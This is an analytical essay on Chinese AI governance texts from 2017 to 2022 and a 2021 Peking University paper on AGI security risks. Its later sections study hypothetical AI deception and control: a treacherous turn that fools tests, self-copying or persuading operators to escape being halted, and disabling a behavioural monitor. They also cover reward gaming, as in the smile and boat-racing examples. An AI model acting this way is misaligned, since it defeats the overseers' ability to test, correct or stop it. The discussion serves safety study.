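While Zeng and his colleagues were working towards the Beijing principles, government bodies and the experts they appointed were writing their own documents about AI. Nearly all of them include a phrase about keeping the technology under control. The earliest is the State Council's plan of July 2017, which also led to the creation of the national expert committee.

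### The 2017 plan and "robot alienation"

The State Council wrote the plan mainly to build an industry. It wanted the core AI industry to exceed 150 billion yuan by 2020 and 1 trillion by 2030, and China to be "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the passages on safety are short and come mostly near the end, among the measures to support the industry's growth.

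The State Council told officials to hold designers accountable for AI systems, supervise how people use them, develop tests and plan for emergencies. Officials should also evaluate systems during research and development for complexity, risk, uncertainty and interpretability (how well people can understand a system's decisions). Evaluation at that stage would suit a very advanced system, because a developer could still stop before finishing a dangerous one. But the State Council didn't say what results should halt development.

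Under the document, officials were to concentrate on AI's effect on employment in the near term and on its effect on "social ethics" in the long term. The drafters did not mention machines escaping human control here, though this would have been a natural place to do so.

The plan comes closest to mentioning loss of control in a passage on international cooperation, which says China will step up the study of major problems that all countries share, "such as robot alienation and safety supervision". The Chinese for "alienation" is 异化, the word Chinese Marxists use when the things people make come to dominate them. More loosely, it can describe anything that changes into something foreign to its own nature. "Robot alienation" could therefore mean robots that turn against their makers, or people who become dependent on robots. The plan doesn't define the term or give an example, and it doesn't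 assign the study to any particular ministry.

### Two white papers on technical standards

Documents on technical standards went into more detail. In January 2018 the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), a think tank under the industry ministry, published its *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper*. More than 30 universities, companies and other organisations contributed, and the national standards agency guided the work. The white paper describes itself as an "initial link" between AI technology, the industry and standards, and says it keeps statements of opinion to a moderate amount.

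The section on safety is nevertheless an argument. In DigiChina's translation it runs as follows:

1. Once someone has started an AI system, it makes decisions without further instructions from a controller.
2. Those decisions may have "unforeseen consequences for humanity", and even the designers may be unable to predict the risks.
3. Nuclear technology needs expensive infrastructure, but anyone with the right skills can make an AI product anywhere, and nobody can easily track how it spreads. Regulators therefore need some other way to control AI.
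4. A system's initial settings influence how it achieves its goals. Designers must make those goals fit the interests and morals of most humans, so that the system still makes fairly safe decisions in unfamiliar surroundings.

The last step is the alignment problem, though not by that name, and is unusual in a document about standards. But the document made the remedy sound easier than it is. OpenAI's boat-racing program had already shown that designers can set a goal carefully and still get behaviour they don't want. The document also warned of hazards when several AI systems work together.

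The comparison with nuclear technology was reasonable for the small programs of 2018. It fits the most capable systems of the following years less well, because training them takes enormous data centres, which a government can find. It still fits well once anyone can copy a finished system.

The white paper later says that AI systems that directly affect human safety "may pose a threat to humans" (可能会对人类构成威胁), so standards bodies and others should regulate and evaluate them before they come into wide use. The context suggests ordinary dangers, such as a driverless car failing to detect a pedestrian, though the phrase alone could be read as a warning about extinction. The same paragraph begins with the collection of personal and biometric data, and the white paper's examples of existing safety standards cover biometric recognition and driverless cars.

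The document's list of 31 standards that China urgently needed supports the same conclusion. Only the last is classed under *anquan*, and it concerns monitoring the security situation of AI systems. Another is a guide to evaluating smart speakers. Still, the rule that somebody should evaluate a dangerous system before its release applies whatever danger the writers had in mind, and developers' later safety frameworks rely on the same rule.

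The second white paper, *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)* (2019), came from TC260, the national committee for information security standards. Its preface begins with remarks by Xi Jinping, who had told a study session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, to watch for AI's potential risks and keep the technology secure, reliable and controllable. Twenty-nine institutions helped write the paper, including Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent, Tsinghua University and IBM's Chinese subsidiary.

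The paper named two properties that make neural networks hard to understand. One is "emergence" (涌现性), where simple rules produce complex behaviour that nobody could work out from any single part. The other is "autonomy", the ability of deep-learning algorithms to "learn and evolve" from huge amounts of unlabelled data without programmers stepping in.

"Evolve" almost certainly refers here to ordinary machine learning, not the kind of self-improvement that Hawking warned about. When a neural network learns, a procedure that people wrote adjusts the numbers inside it, and people still choose the network's design and its training data. The document also states explicitly that it is describing "today's weak AI". Its concern was that a bank or hospital might use a system that nobody could explain.

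Two other items, in a part on infrastructure, matter more for advanced AI. The first is that an AI system may have too many possible states for anyone to test them all, so it can meet a situation its designers never considered. The second is that if a system keeps learning after its release, its behaviour may depend mostly on what it learned when nobody was supervising it. Wang Yanyu made a similar point the next year, when he listed devices that learn from their users as one route to strong AI, though TC260 had made its point without assuming anything about strong AI.

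They equated AGI with strong AI and defined it as self-aware AI at the human level. They thought it was in its infancy and that deep learning was not the way to reach it. Nothing in that discussion is about danger. Their account of the *Asilomar AI Principles* covers all 13 of the principles on ethics and values, including human control, but none of the five on longer-term issues. They also wrote about AI's possible consequences for national security, social ethics and personal safety, where the threats they described were weapons, propaganda, unemployment and accidents.

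### The national expert committee

The science ministry announced the National New Generation AI Governance Expert Committee on 25 February 2019. According to the committee's announcement of its principles, the office in charge of carrying out the 2017 plan had set up the committee to strengthen research on AI's legal, ethical and social problems and to promote global AI governance.

Xue Lan, a public-policy scholar at Tsinghua University, chaired the committee. Its members included the political scientist Gao Qiqi, several people from AI companies, and Huang Tiejun and Zeng Yi, who had both thought hard about machines more capable than people. The company members had a commercial interest because they were helping to write rules that would apply to their own firms. This is common on expert committees and often useful, but it makes strict limits on development less likely.

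The committee could study AI, publish principles and norms, interpret them and guide others in applying them. Its published texts give it no power to inspect a laboratory, license a system, demand information or fine anyone. If it had judged a project dangerous, it would have had to persuade a ministry to act.

### The eight principles of June 2019

Drafting a set of principles was the committee's main job for its first year, and it finished in 16 weeks. It asked for suggestions online, held repeated expert discussions and consulted other parties. On 17 June 2019 it published eight principles for everyone involved in developing AI:

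1. **Harmony and friendliness.** AI should promote human well-being and conform to human values. People should avoid misusing it and must not abuse it.
2. **Fairness and justice.** Developers should remove bias and discrimination at each stage, from collecting data to releasing a product.
3. **Inclusion and sharing.** AI should save resources, narrow the gaps between regions and help people who struggle with technology. Nobody should monopolise data or platforms.
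4. **Respect for privacy.** Organisations should set limits on their use of personal information and let people withdraw their consent.
5. **Safe and controllable.** Developers should make systems more reliable and "gradually" (逐步) make them possible to audit and supervise.
6. **Shared responsibility.** Developers and users should obey the law, and people should learn about an AI system's possible risks and effects.
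7. **Open cooperation.** Countries should work towards a common framework for governing AI while respecting one another's principles and practice.
8. **Agile governance.** Those who govern AI should respect the way the technology develops, find risks promptly and deal with them.

The word "gradually" in the fifth principle is reasonable for products already on sale, which can improve with each version. It would be dangerous for a system that could do irreversible harm before anyone had learned to supervise it.

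The sentence about future AI comes at the end of the eighth principle and has much in common with the Beijing clause of the previous month.

| Part of the sentence | Beijing, May 2019 | Expert committee, June 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| What people should do | "Continuous research" | Continue to research and anticipate (持续开展研究和预判) |
| How firmly | Such research "should be encouraged" | A plain instruction |
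| Whose risks | Augmented intelligence, AGI and superintelligence | "More advanced AI" of the future (未来更高级人工智能) |
| By what further means | Consider "strategic designs" | No mention |
| To what end | AI always benefits society and nature | AI always develops in a direction that benefits humanity (有利于人类) |

The English versions are even closer. China Daily's website carried an English version of the National Governance Committee for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence's *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2019). It says the research is meant "to ensure that AI will always be beneficial", and the same phrase appears in the English text of the Beijing clause. Zeng led one group of drafters and sat on the other, so the committee most likely adapted his sentence.

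Some of the changes make the text stronger. The committee told people to carry out the research, while the Beijing drafters had only wanted others to encourage it, and the committee also added anticipation. It named humanity rather than society as the beneficiary, which leaves less room for an outcome that is good for machines and bad for people. English readers may miss this last change because the translation of *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, has "beneficial to society".

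The change of subject makes the sentence weaker, because "more advanced AI" covers improved translation software as well as AGI and superintelligence. An official could show that the ministry was following the principle by funding a study of better driverless cars. The drafters must have known the more precise terms, since Zeng had just published them, but they chose a vaguer one. They may have thought that "superintelligence" sounded like science fiction in a document linked to a ministry, or the company members may have wanted to avoid alarming their customers. No published record of the drafting shows the reason.

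The sentence also fits poorly under its heading, "agile governance", which means noticing problems quickly and fixing them. That approach works when the problems are small and people get a second chance. The committee seems to have recognised that more advanced AI requires some work in advance, but it put this point under a principle that is otherwise mostly about reacting well.

The committee's members didn't draw attention to the sentence when they introduced the principles. *Principles set to regulate AI research, applications* (Zhang, 2019), a China Daily report from the next day, quotes three of them. Xue spoke about privacy, machine ethics, safety and deepfakes (realistic fake videos). Zeng came about as close as anyone to the sentence's topic when he said that many AI scientists had no training in judging the long-term social and economic effects of their work. Li Renhan seemed more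 interested in reassuring people. "AI is not as uncontrollable or mystical as some people think," he said, and he wanted regulators to leave room for exploration and growth.

English sources can also mislead readers about how binding the principles are. China Daily's version describes research on future risks as "required", but the Chinese sentence has no such word. AGORA lists the document as "enacted" by the central government, which makes it sound like a law, but also accurately describes the principles as "aspirational".

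### The Ethical Norms of September 2021

On 25 September 2021 the committee published a longer document, the *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence*. Its stated purpose was to carry out the 2017 plan and spell out the 2019 principles in detail. The Chinese text on the science ministry's website has 25 articles in six chapters. The first chapter sets out six basic requirements for all work on AI. The next four add 18 specific requirements for people who manage, develop, supply or use AI, and the last covers interpretation and revision.

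The norms apply to individuals, companies and other organisations. They cover officials as well as engineers, because "managing" AI includes making policy, setting standards and allocating resources. Under one article, those who manage AI should respect people's privacy, freedom and dignity and not misuse their powers.

The fourth of the six basic requirements, "ensure controllability and trustworthiness" (确保可控可信), covers human control. It gives people full power to make their own decisions, including the right to choose whether to accept an AI service and the right to leave an interaction with AI or halt an AI system at any time. It also requires that AI always remain under human control (始终处于人类控制之下).

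The third right is to 中止 a system's operations, a verb that usually means to suspend something that may start again, though CSET translates it as "terminate." Chinese lawyers use a different word, 终止, for ending something permanently, so the committee's right is closer to pausing a system than to destroying it with Zhao Tingyang's built-in bomb.

Most of the document suggests that the committee was thinking about ordinary products. The first article lists bias, discrimination and leaks of private information as the problems to prevent. Accepting a service and leaving an interaction are things a customer does with an app or a chatbot. Under matching duties in the chapter on suppliers, companies should give users an easy way to leave an "AI mode", monitor their systems, and be ready to help when somebody has to intervene. South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI gets ethical guidelines for the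 first time* also described the norms as protection for users, in line with Beijing's campaign to rein in large technology companies. China's internet regulator soon made a similar right enforceable. From March 2022, services that recommend content by algorithm had to offer users a simple way to switch the recommendations off.

The right to halt a system also makes the most sense for small products. The committee didn't say which humans hold the right, and was probably picturing one person using one device. The owner of a phone assistant can stop it without affecting anyone else. But if anyone could stop any system at any time, a patient's relative could halt the software that monitors a whole hospital ward.

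The case for reading the clause as a reference to AGI depends on its wording. The committee gave these rights to "humans" (人类), a word that can also mean humanity as a whole, although it used the ordinary word for "users" (用户) in the chapter on suppliers. The clause also ends by demanding that AI as a whole always stay under human control. This would add little for consumers, who could already refuse, leave and halt a service. It makes sense if the committee was worried about systems that might escape human control, which Huang and Zeng had both thought about.

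The everyday reading fits the evidence better. The 2021 norms have their own article on agile governance, but it omits the committee's earlier sentence about more advanced AI, which the committee could have built on if it had wanted to address AGI. The nearest equivalent is an instruction to managers to assess the potential risks of AI's development, monitor them and set up early warnings, with no mention of future systems. The clause is best described as a rule that the committee wrote with existing products in mind, and that covers AGI because it applies to all AI without exception.

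Read literally, the document still seems to forbid anyone from developing a system that people might be unable to control. Keeping AI under human control is one of its basic ethical requirements, and under another article, developers should not carry out AI research that violates ethics. Such a ban would go further than the Beijing principles and have much the same effect as Zhou Zhihua's plea to leave strong AI alone. There is no sign that the committee intended this or that anybody in the industry understood the norms that way.

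The right to halt an AI system would also be of little use if the system could copy itself to other computers or persuade its operators to leave it running, unless engineers had designed it to accept being stopped. The chapter on research does ask for systems that people can verify and predict, neither of which was on the 2019 list. The committee didn't suggest how to achieve this, and left other institutions to write more specific rules. Predictability would help with the problem of halting a system, but TC260 had explained two years earlier why neural networks don't offer much of it.

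### The two documents of 2022

In March 2022 the general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued joint guidance on the ethics of science and technology. It covered every field of research but named AI, medicine and the life sciences as needing particular attention. The best-known Chinese case behind concerns about research ethics was in biology, where the scientist He Jiankui had announced the birth of gene-edited babies in 2018.

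Institutions working in these fields were to set up ethics review committees if their research touched on ethically sensitive matters. The authorities were to list high-risk activities, which would need additional expert review. The guidance also allowed officials to punish researchers by ordering them to stop, taking back their funding and temporarily barring them from publicly funded projects. Wang Yanyu had asked for such penalties in 2020.

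How the guidance applied to AGI depended on the meaning of "sensitive". Gene editing in human embryos clearly qualifies. An attempt to build a machine more capable than people might also qualify, but the guidance didn't say so, and the list of high-risk activities didn't exist yet. An institute could have decided for itself that its AGI project raised no sensitive questions. Detailed national rules for AI came four years later, when the industry ministry (MIIT) finalized its *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* in April 2026. The published draft required companies and universities that create AI models to have a committee check, among other things, that the technology doesn't endanger human life.

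China's foreign ministry published a position paper on the ethical governance of AI on 17 November 2022, less than two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It wrote the paper for other governments and presented it through the United Nations. The ministry recommended that governments put ethics first, make their rules clearer, check AI products before use and cooperate internationally.

The position paper repeated the norms' demand that AI always remain under human control. In the 2021 norms, the expert committee had put this demand next to the rights to refuse a service and leave an interaction. The foreign ministry put it in the part on research and development, alongside advice that developers avoid immature technologies that could have serious negative consequences. That placement better suits a concern about what laboratories might build, but it is weak evidence of a change in thinking,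 since the ministry didn't say which technologies or consequences it meant, and diplomats often reuse approved phrases.

### Which of the texts bound anyone

| Text | Whom it bound | What it says of AGI or superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| State Council plan, 2017 | Ministries and local governments, which had to work towards rules and testing | Safety passages name neither |
| CESI white paper, January 2018 | Nobody | Safety section names neither |
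| Expert committee's principles, June 2019 | Nobody under threat of a penalty | Names neither, but asks for research on "more advanced AI" |
| TC260 white paper, October 2019 | Nobody | Defines AGI and calls it remote, without discussing its dangers |
| Ethical Norms, September 2021 | Nobody under threat of a penalty | Names neither |
| Party and State Council guidance, March 2022 | Officials, and institutions doing ethically sensitive research | Names neither |
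| Foreign ministry's position paper, November 2022 | Nobody; it is an appeal to other governments | Names neither |

Chinese officials and companies pay attention to what a ministry publishes even when it carries no penalties, partly because it may later become a rule, as the right to switch off recommendations did. A company that openly ignored the 2021 norms would have risked trouble with its regulators. But this pressure works only when people know what the authorities want, and they had very little guidance on advanced AI. The 2019 sentence called for research without saying who should do it, and its nearest successor, in 2021, was about potential risks in general.

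In November 2022, no enforceable Chinese rule required a laboratory building an AGI to show that people could stop the system once it was running. The laboratory would have had to obey data and cybersecurity laws, and it might have needed an ethics review. The internet regulator already had binding rules on recommendation algorithms and had just issued more on deepfakes, both with penalties.

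## The 2021 Peking University paper on AGI security risks

*Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* discusses the dangers of AGI by name, while Chinese government bodies wrote about keeping AI under control without doing so. It came out on 1 June 2021 in the journal of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, three months before the national expert committee's ethical norms. In seven pages, Liu and colleagues cover where the danger might come from, how to assess it and what engineers could do about it. They took most of their ideas about superintelligence from Bostrom, so the paper matters mainly because Peking University researchers repeated those ideas in a study for a national academy.

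### The authors and the project

Liu Yuqing is listed first of seven authors, but officials would have recognised the last two, Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen, both of Peking University. Huang ran BAAI, sat on the national expert committee and had been writing about machines that surpass people since 2015. Gao had even better access to China's leaders. He lectured the Politburo on AI on 31 October 2018, and ChinaTalk notes that the Politburo didn't hold another study session on the subject until years later. He also belonged to the committee advising on the 2017 national plan, and CSET's translation of an education ministry notice lists him as a former deputy director of the National Natural Science Foundation, which funds much of China's basic research.

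It is not publicly known whether Gao mentioned AGI to the Politburo. The state news agency's report, which DigiChina translated, covers Xi Jinping's speech at length but records only that Gao explained the subject and made suggestions. Xi spoke mostly about growth and mastering core technologies, and included a sentence on analysing and preventing potential risks.

According to Zhu and Wang's *Development of Content Security Based on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the academy launched the project behind the paper in March 2019. Their study, written for the same project and published in the same issue, is about using AI to find fake news, pornography and politically sensitive material online. Other articles in the issue cover chips and core software, and groups of cooperating drones. The academy was therefore paying for advice on AI security in nearly every sense of *anquan*, and AGI was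 a small part of it.

Gao also co-authored another article in the issue, *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Supervision in China* (Liu, Yang and Gao, 2021), whose first author is a different Liu. It covers deepfakes, insecure smart speakers, biased algorithms and liability for driverless cars. It divides research on AI ethics into three stages, ending with the effects of AI on society as a whole, none of which includes superintelligence. It is hard to tell from this how much Gao himself worried about AGI, whereas Huang's interest is much better documented.

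### AGI as a copy of the brain

Liu and colleagues thought that better narrow algorithms would never be enough to produce an AGI. One of the main routes they described was the neurocomputer (类脑机), a machine that copies the structure of the brain and passes signals as short pulses, or spikes. They expected scientists to analyse brains in enough detail for this within about 20 years. Huang and co-author Yu Zhaofei had reviewed such machines in 2019, so the group was writing partly about the risks of its own research.

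The paper summarises four views from Chinese scientists. Zhang Bo, of Tsinghua University, thought existing methods were flawed and real AI was still far away. The mathematician Xu Zongben expected autonomous intelligence to take decades, because the obstacles were mathematical. Zhou Zhihua argued for leaving strong AI alone, and Huang replied that the evolution of intelligence can't be halted. The paper doesn't argue against Zhou. It concludes that AGI brings both danger and opportunity, so researchers and programmers need safeguards and codes of conduct, which assumes that the research will go ahead.

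They also admit that China was behind the international frontier on AGI safety by "a certain gap" (一定差距), and that Chinese universities and companies concentrated on developing AI and rarely thought about making AGI safe. They may have exaggerated, since researchers often point to a gap before asking for support to fill it. But Huang knew the field, having helped to survey China's ethical principles and its early work on governance technology in *Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China* (Wu, Huang and Gong, 2020). The admission is some of the best evidence about Chinese work on AGI safety in early 2021, because it comes from people with good reason to make that work look substantial.

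The foreign examples are less impressive than their comparison makes them seem. One is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which they credit to OpenAI, although only one of its six authors worked there. The others are a commission the US Congress set up to study AI and national security, and the European Union's expert group, which they say was meant to win influence over the rules. Only *Concrete Problems* is mainly about getting AI systems to do what people intend.

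### Where the danger comes from

The authors trace the risk to models that nobody can explain, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and uncontrollable consciousness.

To show why explanation matters, the paper gives the example of a neurocomputer that diagnoses a patient. Doctors could check how often its diagnoses are right, but not which facts about the patient led to this one, or whether noise among the spikes had changed the result. If people can't explain a system, they can't confirm that nothing is interfering with its objective. The paper also mentions image generators that leave out whatever is too difficult to draw. Each picture may look fine while a whole class of objects is missing from all of them. The paper suggests that training an AGI could produce similar gaps, which an attacker could exploit.

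The researchers' examples of unreliability have little to do with AGI. A European rocket failed because a number was too long for the hardware, and a false assumption in trading software set off the "flash crash" on Wall Street. They put the loss from the crash at over a trillion dollars, though share prices recovered most of it the same day. They reasonably infer that hackers would attack an AGI once people used it widely, but both concerns apply equally to ordinary software.

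The paper's main argument about superintelligence is in its section on consciousness, and it describes the same intelligence explosion that Hawking had described in Beijing. In this argument, people can control the initial agent well, but an AGI could then design the rules of its own development, perhaps far more efficiently than they can. This danger, like the self-rewriting that Zhao Tingyang feared, doesn't depend on consciousness. The paper nevertheless calls it the uncontrollability of autonomous consciousness, and raises a separate worry about whether the law should treat a conscious AGI as a person or as property. Logogram suggests that "consciousness" here covers what English-speaking researchers call situational awareness and scheming, meaning that a system understands its own position and plans around the people in charge of it. That reading makes better sense of the argument, but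 the paper doesn't define the word that way.

Logogram also roughly matches the three sources to a Western division of AI safety into assurance (checking what a system is doing), robustness (keeping it working in unusual conditions) and specification (giving it the right goal). The match is poor for specification. OpenAI's boat-racing program had the wrong goal without rewriting itself or showing any sign of consciousness, and that kind of failure doesn't clearly fit any of the three sources.

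### Capability, motivation and behaviour

In their abstract, Liu and colleagues promise an assessment system for AGI risk. The system has three headings but no scales, tests or thresholds, so two people who used it on the same machine could easily disagree about its risk.

The paper describes AI capability using the roboticist Hans Moravec's picture of human abilities as a landscape, which it takes from the physicist Max Tegmark. Higher ground represents tasks that are harder for computers, and a rising sea covers the tasks they can already do. The critical point comes when the water reaches the design of AI itself, because machines could then replace people in AI research and change would become much faster. The share of AI research done by machines would be a useful warning sign that researchers could track, but the paper doesn't suggest measuring it.

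On motivation, the paper first covers how to build a robust AGI, avoid an arms race in AI weapons and stop AI from increasing inequality. It then discusses the machine's own motives and Bostrom's idea of the **treacherous turn** (背叛转折).

Bostrom imagines developers who keep an AI in an isolated test environment and plan to release it once it has behaved well for long enough. An AI that shared their goals would behave well, but so would one with different goals if it understood the plan, because the developers would otherwise change it or switch it off. The AI with different goals would turn on them only when it was strong enough to win.

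The Chinese version leaves out the deception. It says that nobody need worry about AI while it is weak and under control, but that once it surpasses people in every ability and becomes conscious, people can't be sure it will keep obeying. This sounds like a change in the AI's goals. In Bostrom's version, the goals may have been wrong all along and the AI deceives people while it is weak, so telling them not to worry during that period is bad advice.

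The authors come much closer to Bostrom when they discuss behaviour. They compare controlling an AGI to what economists call a principal-agent problem, in which a principal relies on an agent whose interests may differ and whose actions are hard to observe, as when a shareholder relies on a manager. Shareholders can use audits, bonuses and the threat of dismissal, and they have a fair idea of what a human manager wants and can do. An AGI, however, could devise its own strategies from knowledge and analysis that its principals lack. The authors conclude that people can't infer from an AGI's behaviour in early tests that it will be reliable later, and that "behaviourist methods may fail".

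A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose developers think there is a 20% chance that their system is hiding a harmful goal, and it then passes 1,000 tests. If each test independently had a 1% chance of exposing such a goal, the probability that the system has one would fall to about 1 in 90,000. If a deceptive system would never reveal its goal, the probability would stay at 20% however many tests it passed, because honest and deceptive systems would both pass them all.

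This is the best argument in the paper, though it doesn't make testing useless. Early systems may be bad at pretending, and developers may be able to disguise some tests as real use. Tests can also reveal faults that the system isn't hiding, such as the rocket and trading software failures that worried the authors. But developers can't treat good behaviour as proof of good motives in a system that may recognise what they are looking for.

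### Choosing what the machine wants

If tests can't show what a machine will do later, designers need to give it suitable motives from the start. Bostrom calls this motivation selection, and the paper covers his four methods for doing it.

Direct specification means writing down the AI's motives, either as rules or as a desired result. The paper's example of a rule is Asimov's law that a robot may not harm a human. This law raises the questions of how a designer would weigh one harm against another, define "harm" and "human", or justify leaving out sentient animals and digital minds. The paper expresses doubt that anyone could write rules detailed enough for every situation and get them right the first time.

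To illustrate the problem of specifying a desired result, the paper uses Bostrom's example of an AI told to make people smile. It could make them happy or stimulate their facial muscles. Either would satisfy the instruction, and stimulating the muscles may be easier. If the designers forbid it to touch anyone's face, it could still use drugs or threats. They could instead tell it to make people happy, but they would then have to define happiness precisely enough for a computer. China-US Focus describes a more modern version, in which a chatbot is rewarded when a device detects signs of happiness in the user. Anything that produces those signs would earn the reward, whether or not the user was happy.

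Domesticity means giving the machine modest goals, so that it keeps its own behaviour within limits. Its only goal might be to answer questions with as little effect as possible on anything else. The paper translates the term as 驯化, the word for taming an animal, which suggests an owner subduing the machine, although it correctly explains that the machine would restrain itself. The paper raises no objection to domesticity, but every useful answer affects the world, so designers would still have to specify which effects are acceptable.

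With augmentation, designers start from an agent whose motives are already good and make it more intelligent, for example by speeding up a computer copy of a kind person's brain. According to the paper, the agent's motives might not survive a huge increase in its intelligence. A kind person who suddenly became able to outwit everyone else might not stay kind, and nobody has been able to test this.

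Indirect normativity gives the machine a procedure for working out values instead of specifying them directly. For example, designers could tell it to find out what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, and then to act on the answer. This avoids settling ethics in advance, but an error in the procedure could be as disastrous as an error in a rule. The paper describes the method in a single sentence and doesn't assess it.

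They then discuss **value loading**, which means putting human values into the machine itself. They argue that people can't monitor an AGI's motives all the time, and that it will face endless situations, so a table listing the right response to each would be infinitely large. The values must therefore take a more abstract form, such as formulas and rules. They suggest two ways to produce them. An evolutionary algorithm would generate rules at random, score them and keep the best. Reinforcement learning would let the machine build up values as it learned to earn rewards.

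Both methods require a standard of good values, which the paper doesn't supply. A program needs one to score candidate values, and a person needs one to set rewards. If the score counts smiles, evolution will produce a machine that is very good at causing smiles. Bostrom, whose book is the paper's main source, warned about both methods largely for this reason, since a powerful search can find something that meets the formal test but not the intention behind it.

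In the next paragraph the authors nearly abandon the idea. They write that human values come from a long evolution that is extremely hard to reproduce, and that the process suits the human nervous system, so it could apply only to whole-brain emulation, a complete simulation of a brain. That would require very powerful microscopes and supercomputers to scan a brain, translate the scan into a model and run the model. Logogram found the passage incoherent, more like a set of related thoughts than a serious research proposal. The criticism seems fair, though the difficulty was real and nobody else had solved it by 2021 either.

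### Rules, monitors and standards

The paper's other remedies are closer to ordinary engineering. It proposes dividing an AGI into a value network, which guides its decisions, and an action network, which carries them out. It acknowledges that the value network's reasoning will be hard to restrict, because its algorithm is complex and nobody can fully control its data. Programmers would therefore add explicit rules to the action network and block wrong behaviour one action at a time.

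Such rules could stop a machine from firing a weapon or wiping a hospital's records. They would work less well against a harmful plan made up of individually harmless steps. If a machine ordered parts online, as Jiang Xiaoyuan had imagined, each order might look like normal shopping, and a rule that forbade every order would make the machine useless as an assistant.

Liu and colleagues partly allow for this by adding a monitor that would examine a series of the AGI's actions over time and interrupt it if its behaviour didn't fit the right values. They base the monitor on trusted computing, a set of techniques they call a computer's "immune system". In its usual form, trusted computing checks software against a record of what should be there, so that altered code can't run unnoticed. This would help against hackers, and perhaps against a machine that rewrote its own program. Like Zhao's self-destruct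 device, though, it would miss a program that had a bad goal from the start.

Extending the method from code to values is much harder. The monitor would need a measurable standard of good behaviour, which is what value loading lacked. It would also judge the AGI by its actions, despite the paper's earlier argument that an AGI's actions may not reveal what it will do later. A sufficiently capable machine could behave well until it was able to disable the monitor.

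The proposal is still sensible for weaker systems. Logogram compares it to what researchers now call AI control, the design of safeguards for using systems that people don't trust. Such safeguards can work even if nobody knows the system's goals, as long as they can stop it from doing serious damage. But they work only while the people and tools overseeing the system can keep up with it, and the paper expects AGI to get far ahead of people.

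They call safety standards the strongest guarantee against the risks, but in most of their section on standardization they argue for standard neural network components, training methods and datasets. Their reasons include faster training, easier transfer between machines and better support from chips. Shared data and methods would make experiments easier to repeat, which helps safety research, but faster training also brings the critical point closer. Only their fourth kind of standard, for *anquan* in design, training and operation, deals directly with the danger, and they don't propose any particular requirement.

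A standard can require a test only after someone has invented a good one. The obstacles also affect work on large language models. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025), writing in the same journal, had real models to study but still found that schemes for classifying their risks were fragmented and that governance lagged behind.

The authors want humanity to pool its scientific strength and share its research on AGI, which they think would help people respond to emergencies. It might, but it could also help everyone build AGI sooner, and the authors don't separate safety research from capability research. Their model is a 2018 declaration in which 25 European countries agreed to work together on AI. Most of those countries already shared a parliament and a court, so their agreement is weak evidence about what China and the United States could manage, especially when the technology has military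 uses. The authors had asked how to avoid an arms race, but they don't return to the question here. They then recommend that China train more AGI specialists, particularly at home.

### Seeking the consciousness they feared

One of the paper's recommendations conflicts with its account of the danger. To make AGI easier to understand, the paper proposes basing it on the structure of the brain and on meta-learning, in which a system learns how to learn. It expresses hope that such research will let an AGI "produce autonomous consciousness" (产生自主意识) as humans do. Earlier, the paper lists autonomous consciousness, in the same Chinese words, as a source of uncontrollable risk.

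Logogram offers a charitable reading that would make the two uses of "consciousness" consistent. In the recommendation, the word would mean people's ability to learn quickly from few examples, and in the warning, the ability to evade control. But a machine that can learn almost anything quickly can also learn how its operators check on it, so the recommended ability would probably make the danger worse. Logogram also doubts that meta-learning would help with explanation, since a general method of learning may be more abstract than a narrow skill and so harder to interpret.

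People's understanding of brains is also a weak reason to trust a brain-like machine more than other machines. Neuroscientists can't yet read a person's intentions from the activity of their neurons, and people with normal brains often deceive one another.

Huang's earlier writing suggests a simpler explanation. He wanted to build a superbrain but also thought it might be dangerous, and the paper contains both the ambition and the fear but no way to reconcile them. If autonomous consciousness makes AGI uncontrollable, researchers shouldn't try to create it before they know how to control it. Otherwise, the authors mislabeled their main source of risk.

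The conclusion contains a similar conflict. To protect privacy, the authors want AGI to serve people passively and not learn on its own initiative, but they earlier recommended meta-learning because it would let AI acquire new knowledge automatically.

### Catastrophe by default

Their strongest warning, in the conclusion, is that if AI reaches a certain level and an intelligence explosion follows, the default outcome will inevitably be catastrophic. Bostrom had put the idea as a question in a chapter called "Is the default outcome doom?", but they state it outright. They don't say how likely an explosion is or when it might come. After Hawking and Musk signed the open letter of 2015, however, Huang had said he thought AI would surpass people within 15 to 30 years, "optimistically speaking".

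"Default" here means what happens if nobody prevents it. The paper calls for a "controlled intelligence explosion" (受控制的智能爆发) rather than a halt to development. People would design the starting conditions to keep the results within limits humanity can accept. The paper most needs a method for this step, because it argues earlier that an AGI would take over the rules of its own development. Good starting conditions help only if they survive that process, and the paper had already questioned whether motives would.

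The paper recommends following the progress of AGI, adjusting safeguards as it develops and looking more closely at what Chinese AGI policy should contain. It doesn't specify a ministry, a budget or a level of capability at which a laboratory should stop, so a reader at the academy would have found it difficult to know what to do next. Huang's committee left AGI out of its ethical norms three months later.

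### Translation and later use

The journal's website counts about 23,800 visits to the paper, compared with 18,900 for Gao's article on ethics and 16,700 for Zhu and Wang's. It also shows zero citations for all three, which suggests that the citation counter doesn't work. The visits are weak evidence of influence, since many may have come from abroad or long after 2021.

Brian Tse, who founded the AI safety organisation Concordia Consulting, helped produce an English translation of the paper, along with Cynthia Chen, Yawen Duan, Kwan Yee Ng and Julia Chen. The translators used "security" for *anquan* throughout to avoid guessing which sense was meant each time.

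Tse already knew Huang's views. Tse had quoted Huang's forecast in slides posted by the Future of Life Institute (2019), and was also a founding member of BAAI's network on AI and sustainable development. The translation therefore shows that a small group with contacts in China and abroad thought the paper worth their attention, not that foreign researchers had discovered it independently.

Later writers have cited the paper mainly as evidence that Chinese scientists were thinking about AGI risk before ChatGPT. Logogram criticises much of its content but calls it one of the earliest substantial discussions of AGI by Chinese researchers. That description is fair for technical papers, but philosophers had discussed superintelligence at length before 2021.

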